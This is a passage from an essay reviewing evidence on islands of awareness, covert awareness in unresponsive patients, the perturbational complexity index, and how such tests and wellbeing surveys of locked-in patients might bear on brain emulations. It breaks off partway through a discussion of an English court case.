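Nobody can test for consciousness by questioning a damaged brain region that can neither receive nor send signals. Bayne, Seth and Massimini ask in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* whether consciousness could survive in such conditions. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by input from the body or the outside world and can't be expressed in movement. Patients with covert awareness don't normally qualify, because they can usually still hear or feel. The clearest candidates are a brain kept alive outside the body, a piece of brain tissue grown from stem cells, and a cerebral hemisphere that surgeons have disconnected.

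Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by hemispherotomy, an operation that cuts the damaged hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The child stays conscious through the other hemisphere and can often lead a satisfying life. The disconnected hemisphere cannot report whether it still has experiences of its own.

In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of the isolated cortex's state in the electrical activity of ten children's brains. The team includes the three philosophers and neuroscientists who proposed islands of awareness. Seven of the children had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had a large part of one. The researchers compared recordings made while the children were awake, before surgery and on average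 20 months after it, excluding stretches of epileptic activity.

They measured slow waves, at 0.5 to 2 cycles per second, and a quantity called the spectral exponent. The power P of brain activity generally falls as its frequency f rises, roughly according to

P(f) ∝ f^β

where β is the spectral exponent and is negative. If β is −1, there is ten times as much power at 1 cycle per second as at 10. If β is −3, there is a thousand times as much. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, and researchers have tested it as a marker of consciousness in several conditions.

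After surgery, slow-wave power rose and the exponent became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Neither changed significantly in the opposite hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues compared the exponents with those of 44 children without neurological abnormalities, recorded both awake and asleep. The opposite hemispheres had values close to those of wakefulness, while the isolated cortex had values between those of the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep. In nine of the ten children, the exponent in the isolated cortex was outside the range of the awake comparison group. This difference between the hemispheres lasted for up to three years.

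The likely cause is the loss of signals from below the cortex, which normally help keep the cortex awake. The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other hemisphere but didn't slow down. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* likewise found that cutting the links between the hemispheres in adults isn't enough to make one side sleep alone.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, which is reasonable but not certain. About 70 per cent of reports from the deepest stage of sleep describe no experience, but the rest describe some. Some people with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome are conscious despite strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes might also have missed a small active area. Compared with natural sleep, the isolated cortex had smaller and longer slow waves, and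 it lacked the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces.

Brain scans are more ambiguous. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy to study the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people remember or daydream. In the eight isolated hemispheres where damage had largely spared this network, activity in its regions still rose and fell together much as it does in healthy people. But the usual opposition between this network and others was weaker, which the researchers think would suggest a reduced level of consciousness, if the hemispheres are conscious at all. Colombo and colleagues point out that activity in the default-mode network can also persist in coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep. The electrical evidence therefore seems more informative,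 although Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, question whether measures tested on whole humans and animals can be trusted for isolated tissue.

### Running an emulated region alone

Researchers will probably emulate parts of a human brain long before they emulate a whole one. Suppose a laboratory studying epilepsy builds a detailed model of one hemisphere's cortex and runs it without senses, a body or a brainstem. The model would correspond to the disconnected hemisphere rather than to the child, and if accurate, it should fall into the same slow waves. Those waves would be some reason to think that nobody was suffering in it.

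However, the laboratory might not want a model that sleeps all the time. Its researchers could easily add a steady background signal to replace the missing input from the brainstem, or set the modelled neurons to their waking level of excitability. Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility that replacing this input in a real hemisphere could restore some form of consciousness. A substitute could work if the input only puts the cortex into the right state. But the structures below the cortex may be part of what constitutes consciousness, in which case no isolated cortex could be conscious, however active it was.

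Nobody knows which of these is true, so the researchers would be much less reassured once they made their model useful. The sensible precaution would be to run it in its slow, sleep-like state unless an experiment needed something else, and to keep the waking periods short. A smaller model would probably be less worrying. Bayne and colleagues describe experiments in which isolated pieces of cortex measuring 10 by 6 millimetres became active only once every 10 to 30 seconds, while pieces of 30 by 20 millimetres produced slow waves about once a second.

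An island could also form by accident. If an emulation's two hemispheres ran on separate computers and the connection between them failed, the one without a brainstem model might drift towards sleep, or it might stay awake because its builders had fixed its chemistry at a waking level. The other hemisphere could keep talking to visitors, perhaps without noticing any change, and truthfully say that it felt fine. Bayne and colleagues ask whether experiences in a disconnected hemisphere would belong to a second subject, with interests of its own, or to one person with two streams of experience. Either way, the talking hemisphere couldn't report on the other's condition.

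### How much a few patients can establish

Much of this evidence comes from very few people, and their injuries were rarely as neat as the theories require. Some patients' blindsight depends on surviving islands of primary visual cortex, although *From Cortical Blindness to Conscious Visual Perception* notes that others have it without any working tissue there. Nobody ever mapped DB's damage carefully, because he had metal clips in his brain. An emulation would be easier to examine, because its builders could check whether a region was completely absent.

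Many of the patients also had years to adapt. GY was injured as a child, and children with hydranencephaly never had most of the missing tissue. All ten of Colombo's patients had brain malformations or injuries from around the time of birth, so a healthy adult hemisphere might behave differently after disconnection. If a patient can suffer without most of the anterior cingulate, this may be because other regions have gradually taken over its functions. That could not happen in an emulation without plasticity.

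A patient missing one brain region still has a great deal of working brain. Some patients are conscious without a primary visual cortex, others without the insula and others without a hippocampus. These cases don't show that an emulation lacking all three would be conscious, just as being able to live without either kidney doesn't mean that a person can live without both. The comparison with patients is therefore most useful for an otherwise accurate emulation with a single gap. If the emulation also had small errors throughout, these cases would still be a reason not to assume that it felt nothing, but they wouldn't be evidence that it had any experiences.

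## Whether covert awareness could be found in an unresponsive emulation

GY and H.M. could tell researchers what they saw or felt. Many patients with severe brain injuries can't speak, point or squeeze a hand, and a damaged emulation might likewise run without responding to its operators. Doctors who suspect covert awareness in a patient can ask her to imagine something and look for the effect in her brain activity. They can also stimulate her brain directly and measure its response. Researchers designed both methods for living patients, so we have to infer what they could reveal about an emulation.

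### Imagining tennis

In 2006, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues tested a young woman who had a severe brain injury and a diagnosis of vegetative state. While a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracked her brain activity through changes in the blood supply, they sometimes told her to imagine playing tennis and sometimes to imagine walking through her home. According to *Neural Reconstruction in Disorders of Consciousness*, the tennis instruction activated her supplementary motor areas, which help to plan movements. The instruction about her home activated a different region, which healthy people use when they think about places.

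The result depends on comparisons between instructions and with healthy volunteers. If researchers had given only one instruction, her brain might have been reacting as it would to any speech. They learned which regions to look at by testing healthy volunteers beforehand, so they couldn't pick out a chance fluctuation elsewhere and call it imagery.

The word "tennis" might still set off activity in movement areas without the patient deciding to imagine anything. Such a reaction should fade quickly, so researchers look for activity that continues until they tell the patient to stop. A later experiment by Monti and colleagues gives better evidence of deliberate imagining. *Covert Cognition in Disorders of Consciousness* (Schnakers, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) reports that 5 of the 54 patients in that experiment could do the imagery tasks, and that one of them answered questions about their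 own life by using one kind of imagery for yes and the other for no.

The researchers' words gave no clue to the right answer. A patient asked whether she has a brother must understand the question, remember her family, recall which kind of imagery means yes, and keep imagining it long enough for the scanner to detect. Relatives can check the answers, and someone guessing would get six right in a row only once in 64 attempts on average. A patient who can answer questions can also say whether she is in pain, which researchers cannot determine by scanning an uncommunicative patient, as *Can she hear me?* discusses.

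### One patient in four

The early studies were small and mostly came from single hospitals. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, combined data on 353 adults, collected at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale that covers hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. In this examination, 112 patients visibly responded to commands and 241 did not. Of those 241, 140 were in a coma or had unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS), and 101 were in a minimally conscious state.

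Within a week of this examination, each patient also had a test with fMRI, EEG (which records electrical activity through the scalp), or both. The tasks included imagining a game of tennis, imagining opening and closing a hand, and trying to open and close a hand. Automated analysis was used to determine whether the patient had responded. Patients who had both tests counted as responding if either result was positive.

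| Patients who responded in the tests | fMRI only | EEG only | Both tests | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 11 of 61 (18%) | 13 of 101 (13%) | 36 of 79 (46%) | 60 of 241 (25%) |
| Visible response to commands | 10 of 32 (31%) | 8 of 37 (22%) | 25 of 43 (58%) | 43 of 112 (38%) |

About one in four patients who seemed unable to follow commands did follow them in their brain activity, a condition called cognitive motor dissociation (CMD). The rate was 20 per cent among patients in a coma or with UWS, and 32 per cent among those who were minimally conscious. Schnakers and colleagues had earlier pooled smaller studies and found no reliable difference between similar groups. The cause of the injury seems to matter more. In the 2024 study, 36 per cent of unresponsive patients with traumatic injuries had CMD, compared with 9 per cent of those whose hearts had stopped.

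The figure of one in four can't be taken as an estimate for all unresponsive patients, because the centres didn't choose patients at random and those with older injuries had survived long enough to reach a specialist centre. The rate also ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, perhaps because the centres used different tasks and admitted different patients.

The results for the other 112 patients are more worrying, because the tests missed 69 of them even though all 112 had responded to commands in front of an examiner. Imagining an action for several minutes takes more memory and concentration than squeezing a hand once, and patients' alertness rises and falls. The centres had also set strict criteria to avoid false positives. Even healthy volunteers did not always pass, with pass rates between 70 and 100 per cent in the small studies that the centres used to check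 their methods.

The fMRI and EEG tests hardly agreed with each other either. Their agreement was between 0.02 and 0.04, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the tests measure different abilities. Some of the positive results may also have been wrong.

### What a negative result proves

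Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an unresponsive patient can follow commands. If she can, the 2024 study suggests that a test will detect it about 38 per cent of the time, which is its sensitivity. Assume that if she can't, the test will correctly come out negative 95 per cent of the time, which is its specificity. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(can follow commands, given a negative result) = (0.62 × 0.2) / (0.62 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 14%

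P(can follow commands, given a positive result) = (0.38 × 0.2) / (0.38 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 66%

If a doctor starts with a 20 per cent probability that a patient is aware, a positive result more than triples it, while a negative result lowers it only to 14 per cent. A starting probability of 50 per cent would fall to 39 per cent after a negative result. Three negative results in a row would lower the 20 per cent to about 6 per cent if the tests were independent, but they probably aren't. A patient who could squeeze a hand once but tires after a few seconds may fail every time.

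The true sensitivity may be lower than 38 per cent, because that figure comes from patients who were well enough to respond visibly. A patient may also be aware but unable to follow commands. *Early discrimination of cognitive motor dissociation from disorders of consciousness* (Pincherle, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) found that 12 of 49 patients with severe brain injuries had aphasia, a loss of language. Such a patient may recognise her daughter's voice but understand nothing the doctor says.

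Some newer tests avoid heavy demands on patients' memory and concentration. *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* describes two adolescents with severe injuries who only had to listen to a story. Their recordings contained signs that their brains were processing both the sounds and the meaning. However, a positive result on this kind of test is weaker evidence of awareness, because a brain might process some meaning without any experience. Following a command for several minutes is much harder to explain without experience.

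### Positive results without any commands

The assumed specificity of 95 per cent may be too high for some tests. Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, rebuilt ten published methods for detecting command-following in EEG recordings. They ran the methods on recordings from patients who had received no commands, so every positive result was a false alarm. Seven methods flagged between 0 and 7 per cent of patients with ordinary clinical recordings, but the other three flagged between 14 and 23 per cent. One of those three also flagged 38 per cent of recordings of random noise.

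If one positive result is enough to count a patient as aware, repeating the test makes a false positive more likely. With one method, the share of patients flagged rose from 14 per cent after one run to 63 per cent after seven. Doctors have good reason to repeat tests, because patients' alertness varies, but they need a stricter criterion when they do.

If a test had a false-alarm rate of 23 per cent, a positive result in the earlier example would raise the probability only from 20 to 29 per cent. The figure of one in four would also mean something different. If the tests detect 38 per cent of patients who can follow commands, then

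share who can follow commands = (0.25 − false-alarm rate) / (0.38 − false-alarm rate)

If the tests' false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, about 60 per cent of the apparently unresponsive patients could follow commands, but if it is 20 per cent, little more than a quarter could. These figures are rough because they assume that the tests work equally well on both groups of patients.

For its centres' EEG tests, the 2024 study cites one of the three doubtful methods, which compares the strength of different EEG frequencies. This doesn't show that any particular patient's result in that study was a false alarm. Gorenshtein and colleagues point out that they rebuilt the methods from publications, that independent versions of two methods disagreed with theirs, and that patients who hear commands without following them might produce a different rate of false alarms. They also found a correction for the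 frequency method that reduced false alarms from 23 per cent to under 1 per cent in new patients, and still detected 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. But the corrected method could rarely tell whether patients were imagining left-hand or right-hand movements, so a positive result may show only that the patient is making some kind of effort.

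### Measuring the response to a pulse

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) doesn't require a patient to hear, understand or cooperate. Researchers hold a magnetic coil against her head and deliver a brief pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex below it fire. *Assessing Consciousness through Neurofeedback and Neuromodulation* explains that when people are awake, the resulting activity spreads to other regions, but during non-REM sleep it stays near the place where the pulse arrived. The index measures how widespread and varied the response is. *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness* describes the calculation, which works roughly as follows:

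1. Record the EEG response for about 300 milliseconds after each pulse.
2. Estimate which parts of the cortex the response came from, and make a table with a row for each part and a column for each moment. Enter 1 where the activity was statistically significant and 0 where it wasn't.
3. Compress the table with the Lempel-Ziv method, which looks for repeated patterns, much as software does when it makes a file smaller.
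4. Adjust the result for the size of the table and the proportion of ones.

In symbols,

PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where L is the number of entries in the table, c is the number of distinct patterns that the compression finds, and H is the entropy of the entries, which is highest when ones and zeros are equally common. A random table would score about 1.

A response produces a table that is easy to compress if it stays in one place or if every region does the same thing at the same time. A high score requires activity that spreads through the cortex but differs from place to place. *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues, 2018) links the loss of complexity in UWS to brief silences in the cortex like those of sleep. This fits the slow waves that Colombo's team later found in disconnected hemispheres.

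Unresponsive patients can't report whether they are conscious, so researchers need another way to decide what brain-complexity score indicates consciousness. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) set a cut-off using people who could report whether they had been conscious, for example after waking from sleep or anaesthesia. This single cut-off separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error. Among patients who couldn't report, about 95 per cent of those who were minimally conscious scored above the same cut-off, as did 9 of 43 with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (UWS).

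In *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, another team tested the index on a separate group of patients. The index put 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients above the cut-off, and 4 of 11 patients with UWS. Across the two studies, 13 of 54 patients with UWS had scores typical of conscious people. Nobody can check whether those 13 were conscious, but the index had correctly classified everyone who could say whether they had been conscious.

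A low score is much more informative than a failed imagery test. If the index detects 92 per cent of conscious patients and has a specificity of 95 per cent, a low score lowers the probability of consciousness from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent. This assumes that the index works as well for covertly aware patients as for minimally conscious ones. The index can also fail for technical reasons. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* that the coil affects the brain's surface more strongly than deeper structures, and that stimulating badly damaged tissue may produce no response at all.

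### Reading an emulation's internal states

The operators of an emulation could avoid many of these problems. They could read the state of every modelled neuron without electrodes, and could stimulate any part of the model, including the deep structures that a coil hardly reaches. They could also repeat a test under identical conditions, which is impossible with a patient because she is never in exactly the same state twice.

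The operators could save the emulation's state and tell it to imagine playing tennis when it hears a tone. They could then return to the saved state and tell it to imagine tennis at once and stop when it hears the tone. If both runs used the same random numbers, any difference between them would come from the instructions. A lasting difference after the tone would be hard to explain as an automatic reaction, since the emulation would have heard the same tone and the same word "tennis" both times. The operators could repeat this from hundreds of saved states, so they would be unlikely to miss an emulation that was alert only occasionally. But each run might put the emulation through another minute of confusion or distress, so they should do no more runs than they need.

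Even with complete access to the emulation's states, the operators wouldn't know which pattern of activity counts as imagining tennis. Before the detailed scan, they could ask the original person to do the imagery tasks in an ordinary brain scanner, and later look for the same patterns in her emulation. A match would be good evidence that the emulation was following the instruction, but a mismatch would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because damage might have changed how it imagines things without destroying the ability.

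The operators could also find out where an instruction gets lost. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* points out that a patient may fail to follow an instruction because of a fault at any step between hearing it and moving. Doctors often have to guess which step has failed, but the operators of an emulation could follow the signal from the simulated ear onwards. If it never reached the areas that process language, the emulation would have failed the test without receiving the instruction. The operators should then repair the connection and test the emulation again before drawing any conclusion about awareness.

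### Adding a missing output

A patient's only working output may be too slight to detect in a standard examination. Pincherle and colleagues used a more sensitive bedside test for small movements that appear intentional. Of 37 patients classed as comatose or having UWS on the standard scale, 26 showed at least one sign of remaining cognition.

Some of those signs are open to doubt. Jöhr, Aureli and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, describe a 53-year-old man who didn't respond to anyone after a car accident. On day 24 he grimaced at a painful stimulus and pulled his limb away in a way that two examiners judged too purposeful for a reflex. The standard scale first detected awareness on day 44, when he followed something with his eyes. He later answered simple questions, shaved himself and walked with a frame. He may already have been aware on day 24, when the standard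 scale didn't detect it, or he may have become aware between the two dates. An imagery test might have settled this, but nobody gave him one.

The operators of an emulation could go further and attach a simulated voice if its builders had never connected the areas that control speech, much as clinicians give a locked-in patient a communication device. If the emulation then answered questions, the operators would know that it could understand and respond, and they wouldn't need to infer this from patterns of activity.

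Researchers would learn less if an emulation stayed silent after they gave it a new voice than if it spoke. Six of the patients in Pincherle's study had nerve or muscle disease, and a new voice might help an emulation with an equivalent fault. But 13 had a frontal syndrome that greatly reduces a person's tendency to start moving or speaking. An emulation with that kind of damage might understand every word and say nothing, even with a working voice. The standard scale had classed nine of those 13 patients as unconscious, yet all 13 had recovered consciousness by the time they left the unit.

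The new output could also produce the answers itself. If the operators used a language model to turn the emulation's disordered activity into sentences, it might produce "I'm comfortable, thank you" from almost any input. Replacing a failed speech system with a model trained on someone's letters raises the same difficulty. Gorenshtein's method suggests a simple check, which is to feed the language model random noise or activity from an emulation that nobody had spoken to. If fluent answers still came out, they would be coming from the language model.

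An output too simple to add content of its own would be safer, such as one signal for yes and another for no. The operators could then ask about things that the original person knew but the people who built the output didn't, such as the name of her first teacher. Correct answers would show that the emulation had understood the questions and still had some of her memories, but they couldn't show that it had any experiences.

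### The lack of a benchmark

Operators could measure an emulation's complexity index fairly easily. They would deliver a simulated pulse to the modelled cortex, calculate what EEG electrodes on a simulated head would record, and compress the response in the usual way. If they had measured the original person both awake and in deep sleep, they could check whether the emulation's score was closer to her waking score or her sleeping one.

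Researchers would still need a reason to believe that a high score indicated experience in an emulation. They trust the index in patients because they first tested it on people who could say whether they had been conscious, and we already accept that such reports are usually right. An equivalent test would require a group of emulations known to be conscious at some times and unconscious at others. A healthy emulation could report that it had been dreaming, but it might say the same even if it had no experiences. This is Farah's problem of other minds again, and *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* points out that it leaves every test relying on indirect signs.

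Testing healthy emulations could still show what level of complexity, or what response to commands, normally accompanies reports of being awake and aware in emulations of that design. A damaged emulation with similar results would probably have kept the functions those reports depend on. This would raise r in the earlier calculation, but not s, the chance that such an emulation can have experiences at all.

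A test that works well in people may also give false alarms in other systems. Bayne, Seth and colleagues made this point about command-following in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024). It is good evidence of consciousness in a patient but may not be in some AI systems. A voice assistant, for example, follows a command when it turns on the lights. The complexity index has a similar weakness. A small program with no model of a brain could respond to each pulse with the same scrambled sequence of ones and zeros. The response would count as significant because it is the same every time, and it would hardly compress because it is scrambled. The program could score close to 1, well above the values of 0.32 to 0.49 that researchers first reported for minimally conscious patients.

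A complex response in an emulation, unlike one in a trick program, would arise for much the same reasons as in a brain. That makes a high score more meaningful, provided the builders didn't adjust the model to obtain it. But the argument depends on the emulation's likeness to a brain as well as on the score, and people who think experience requires living tissue will deny that this likeness is enough. Under integrated information theory, the operators would need to examine the computer's physical circuits instead of the simulated cortex.

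### Extending tests beyond human beings

Bayne and colleagues propose comparing tests for consciousness by their target population, their estimated specificity and sensitivity, and, as *All animals are conscious in their own way* summarises, how confident we can reasonably be in those estimates. For emulations, confidence is the main problem. Operators might measure precisely how often a test detects command-following but still have little idea how often it detects experience.

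Bayne and colleagues also distinguish several ways a test can be valid, one of which is by predicting a relevant outcome. Recovery is a sensible outcome to use for patients, because a patient who recovers can sometimes confirm that she had been aware, as Kate Bainbridge did. Bayne and colleagues say the relevant outcome is less clear for infants, animals or AI systems.

A damaged emulation has a closer equivalent to recovery than most AI systems do. Suppose its operators repair it, and it then repeats a conversation that two technicians had beside its simulated bed while it was unresponsive. This would show that it had taken in and stored what they said, which would be a good reason to take more care around other emulations with similar test results. But people would doubt that an emulation could feel fear at all, and its memory of the conversation wouldn't resolve that doubt. Nobody had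 this doubt about Bainbridge when she described her fear, because she was human.

One strategy for validating tests is to adapt those that people already accept, as we would by using the imagery test on an emulation. Another is to start with a theory of consciousness and test for whatever consciousness requires under that theory. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that different theories can imply opposite conclusions about the same AI system, so we would first need a reason to prefer one theory. For example, an emulation could pass a test based on what information its modelled brain makes available for reasoning and speech, but fail one that required a living body.

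Bayne and colleagues recommend starting with difficult human cases, such as infants, fetuses and patients with disorders of consciousness, before moving on to animals, AI and brain organoids. This seems sensible, because each new group should share enough with the last one for earlier results to be of some use. Emulations don't have an obvious place in this order, because a good emulation of a human brain would be organised more like a patient's brain than any animal's brain is, but would be made of something less like it than an insect's brain is.

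### Comparison with brain organoids

Organoids present almost the opposite problem. They consist of living human cells, so someone who thinks consciousness requires life can't rule them out on that ground. But they have little of a whole brain's organisation, and none has ever been part of a person who could report an experience. The imagery test is useless for organoids because they can't hear or understand a command.

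Researchers could stimulate an organoid and measure the complexity of its response, but they couldn't judge the result by the cut-off used for patients. That cut-off comes from scalp recordings of whole human brains, and a similar number from a few millimetres of tissue under different electrodes might mean something else. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* says that applying such measures to organoids will require comparative validation. Researchers would have to decide what to compare organoids with, since neither a sleeping adult nor a slice of animal cortex is a close match.

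A whole-brain emulation would be easier to measure on the clinical scale than an organoid, because it could have a simulated scalp with electrodes placed as they would be on the original person. So success with organoids would do little to validate the index for emulations. It might show that the index works in small pieces of living tissue, but the doubt about emulations is whether it works in something that isn't alive.

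Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones in an emulation. Suppose the original person scored high whenever she was awake, but her emulation scores as low as she did in deep sleep, wherever the operators deliver the pulse. Functionalists would have good reason to think the emulation wasn't conscious at the time, and people who believe consciousness requires life would already think so. A high score would leave the two groups disagreeing. Even after a low score, the operators would need to test the emulation again whenever they changed its settings, because a repair to the modelled brainstem might wake it.

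## Whether an impaired existence is a bad one, and when it may be ended

Even if operators were sure that a damaged emulation was conscious, they would still have to decide whether to keep it running. Consciousness gives someone a life that can go well or badly, as Kahane and Savulescu argued about patients, but we can't tell which from consciousness alone. The simplest way to find out is to ask, and the answers of people with locked-in syndrome are a good place to start, because they have lost about as much as anyone who can still answer reliably.

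### How locked-in patients rate their lives

*A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) reports on a questionnaire sent to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one replied (54 per cent), and 65 answered fully enough to be included. Patients rated their present lives from −5, for the worst period they had known, to +5, for the best period before they became locked in. The researchers counted anyone at 0 or above as happy. By that definition, 47 patients (72 per cent) were happy, with a median rating of +3, and 18 (28 per cent) were unhappy, with a median of −4.

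Only 4 of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wished for it. But 58 per cent said they wouldn't want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and even among the happy patients only about half wanted resuscitation. So someone can rate her life as good and still not want to be resuscitated. For an emulation, the nearest equivalent might be restarting it from a saved copy after a crash. Its operators shouldn't assume that a contented emulation would want this.

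The true share of happy patients could be very different from 72 per cent, because the researchers had no usable ratings from 103 of the 168 people they invited. The share would be 28 per cent (47 people) if all 103 were unhappy, and 89 per cent (150 people) if all were happy. Neither extreme is likely, but Bruno and colleagues suspect that the people with the worst lives were the least likely to reply, and the 26 who replied incompletely had more pain than those they included. Patients also needed a helper to fill in the form, and a patient may not want to tell the wife who nurses him that he is miserable.

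Patients who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. To separate these explanations, researchers need to follow the same people over time. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, contacted 197 patients in 2007 and heard from 67, of whom 39 replied again six years later. Of the 30 patients who rated their lives both times, eleven had improved, ten had stayed the same and nine had got worse. This suggests stability more than steady adaptation, but these patients had typically been locked in for years before the study began, so most of the adapting may already have happened.

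A Polish team interviewed 19 people who were locked in by ALS, mostly using a camera that tracked where they looked on a virtual keyboard. *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) reports that 11 rated their lives above the midpoint of the same scale and 8 below it. About a quarter had clinically relevant depression. Yet all 17 who breathed through a surgically fitted ventilator said they would choose it again, although 12 had first received it in an emergency. The team had tried to reach 103 patients through their carers, so the 19 it interviewed may also have been doing unusually well.

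Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, reviewed 13 studies and found reasonable wellbeing in most of them. Patients did worse in the two studies whose participants had become injured or ill most recently. The researchers also report that 27 to 68 per cent of patients had thoughts of suicide or euthanasia, but the upper figure looks like a mistake, because 68 per cent of patients in Bruno's survey never thought of suicide.

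Physical pain is a separate problem, and carers may not notice it. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients said they had pain, and most of those 25 didn't tell clinical staff. An emulation that can speak might also not report pain, so operators should ask about it regularly.

### Why outsiders expect worse

Many people think they would rather die than live with a severe brain injury. Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, cites a survey in which 62 per cent of healthcare professionals said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a minimally conscious state. In another survey, 41 per cent of the public said the same and 36 per cent were unsure. He argues that healthy people are poor judges of such lives, noting that they rate life with many serious conditions, including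 stroke and muscular dystrophy, as worse than the people living with them do.

One reason may be that people who imagine a disability focus on what it would change. Someone who imagines being paralysed thinks about not walking, and forgets that she would still spend much of the day listening to the radio or talking to her sister. Healthy people also underestimate how well they would adapt. Patients may find new goals or change their idea of a good life, which researchers call response shift.

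The evidence that relatives make this mistake about locked-in patients is weaker than many summaries suggest. In the Polish study, carers significantly overestimated how depressed the patients were. They also rated the patients' quality of life lower than the patients did, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Graham's argument is stronger because it also draws on research into many other disabilities.

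If a man who used to live for rock climbing now lives for his grandchildren's visits and says his life is good, his answer is good evidence that his life is worth living to him, though it may not show that he is as well off as before. We could object that patients who report response shift have merely lowered their standards, but it isn't clear what he has got wrong.

An emulation may be less able to adapt. One built without plasticity might keep feeling the loss as sharply as on its first day. Bruno and colleagues recommend that doctors respond sympathetically to early requests to die but propose waiting until the patient's wellbeing has settled, which may take up to a year. The same advice makes sense for an emulation that can learn. Linssen and Koene point out that operators could run an emulation faster or slower than real time, so the year should be measured in the emulation's own time.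 If it ran at a tenth of normal speed, a calendar year would give it only about five weeks to adjust.

Operators could also make an emulation contented, for example by fixing its modelled neuromodulators at levels that go with cheerfulness. It might then rate its life at +4 whatever happened to it, even if it lost its memory or its friends. We trust patients' ratings partly because their moods can respond to how things are going. Operators would have to let the emulation's mood vary again before they could learn anything from its ratings.

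### When the patient can't answer

Every patient in Rousseau's study could communicate. Those who relied on a yes-no code rated their lives lower than the others (a median of 2 versus 3), although the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for suicidal thoughts. We should therefore be careful about applying the surveys to people with cognitive motor dissociation (CMD), most of whom can't communicate even with a yes-no code.

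Graham accepts that patients with CMD might not give the same answers. He puts the burden of proof on those who say that these lives aren't worth living, because letting someone die normally harms them. He also thinks the patients' abilities could allow them a reasonable life. One man whom doctors had presumed unaware for 12 years answered questions in a scanner, saying that he wasn't in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television. Another patient, unresponsive for 16 years, watched a short film, and his brain activity rose and fell much as healthy viewers' did, which suggests that he was following the plot.

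These examples are encouraging, but the burden of proof seems less one-sided than Graham suggests. If a patient is in torment, keeping her alive harms her too, and we can't presume she isn't in torment just because death is usually bad. The better lesson is that nobody should decide from a diagnosis alone that a patient would be better off dead. Doctors can also try to improve her life without first settling whether it is worth living.

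According to *Can she hear me?*, by the palliative-care specialist Alice Hawkins, painful stimuli activate higher cortical networks in minimally conscious patients, which suggests that they can process pain to some degree. Researchers have often assumed that patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome can't feel pain, but others think structures below the cortex may be enough to feel it. Given this disagreement and how often patients are misdiagnosed, Hawkins thinks doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those who fail tests for cognitive motor dissociation. One patient who had failed such a test later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it.

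Many painkillers make patients drowsier, and a drowsy patient may lose the few minutes a day in which she can respond. An emulation's operators might avoid this problem by blocking pain signals before they reach the brain model, but that wouldn't remove every source of suffering. Hawkins worries about existential distress, such as fear or the loss of any purpose. Most people cope with such feelings partly by distracting themselves, which an immobile patient can hardly do. Hawkins recommends music, comfortable surroundings and the voices of loved ones, and using brain-based communication to give patients some control, even if they will never recover. Operators could offer an emulation all of these if its hearing worked.

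### Best interests and past wishes

People deciding for a patient may ask what she would have chosen (substituted judgement) or what is in her best interests. English law uses a best-interests test that takes her past wishes into account. If she made a valid advance decision that covers the treatment, that decision is binding and the test is not needed. Two English cases about minimally conscious patients show how much the outcome can depend on the weight a court gives to less formal wishes.

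*W v M & Ors*, decided by Baker (2011), concerned a woman known as M, who was 43 when inflammation of the brain left her severely disabled. Doctors thought she was in a vegetative state, and in 2007 her family applied to withdraw her artificial nutrition and hydration. Investigations for the case showed that she could press a buzzer on command, so she was minimally conscious. Her family eventually went ahead with the application, saying she would not have wanted to live like this.

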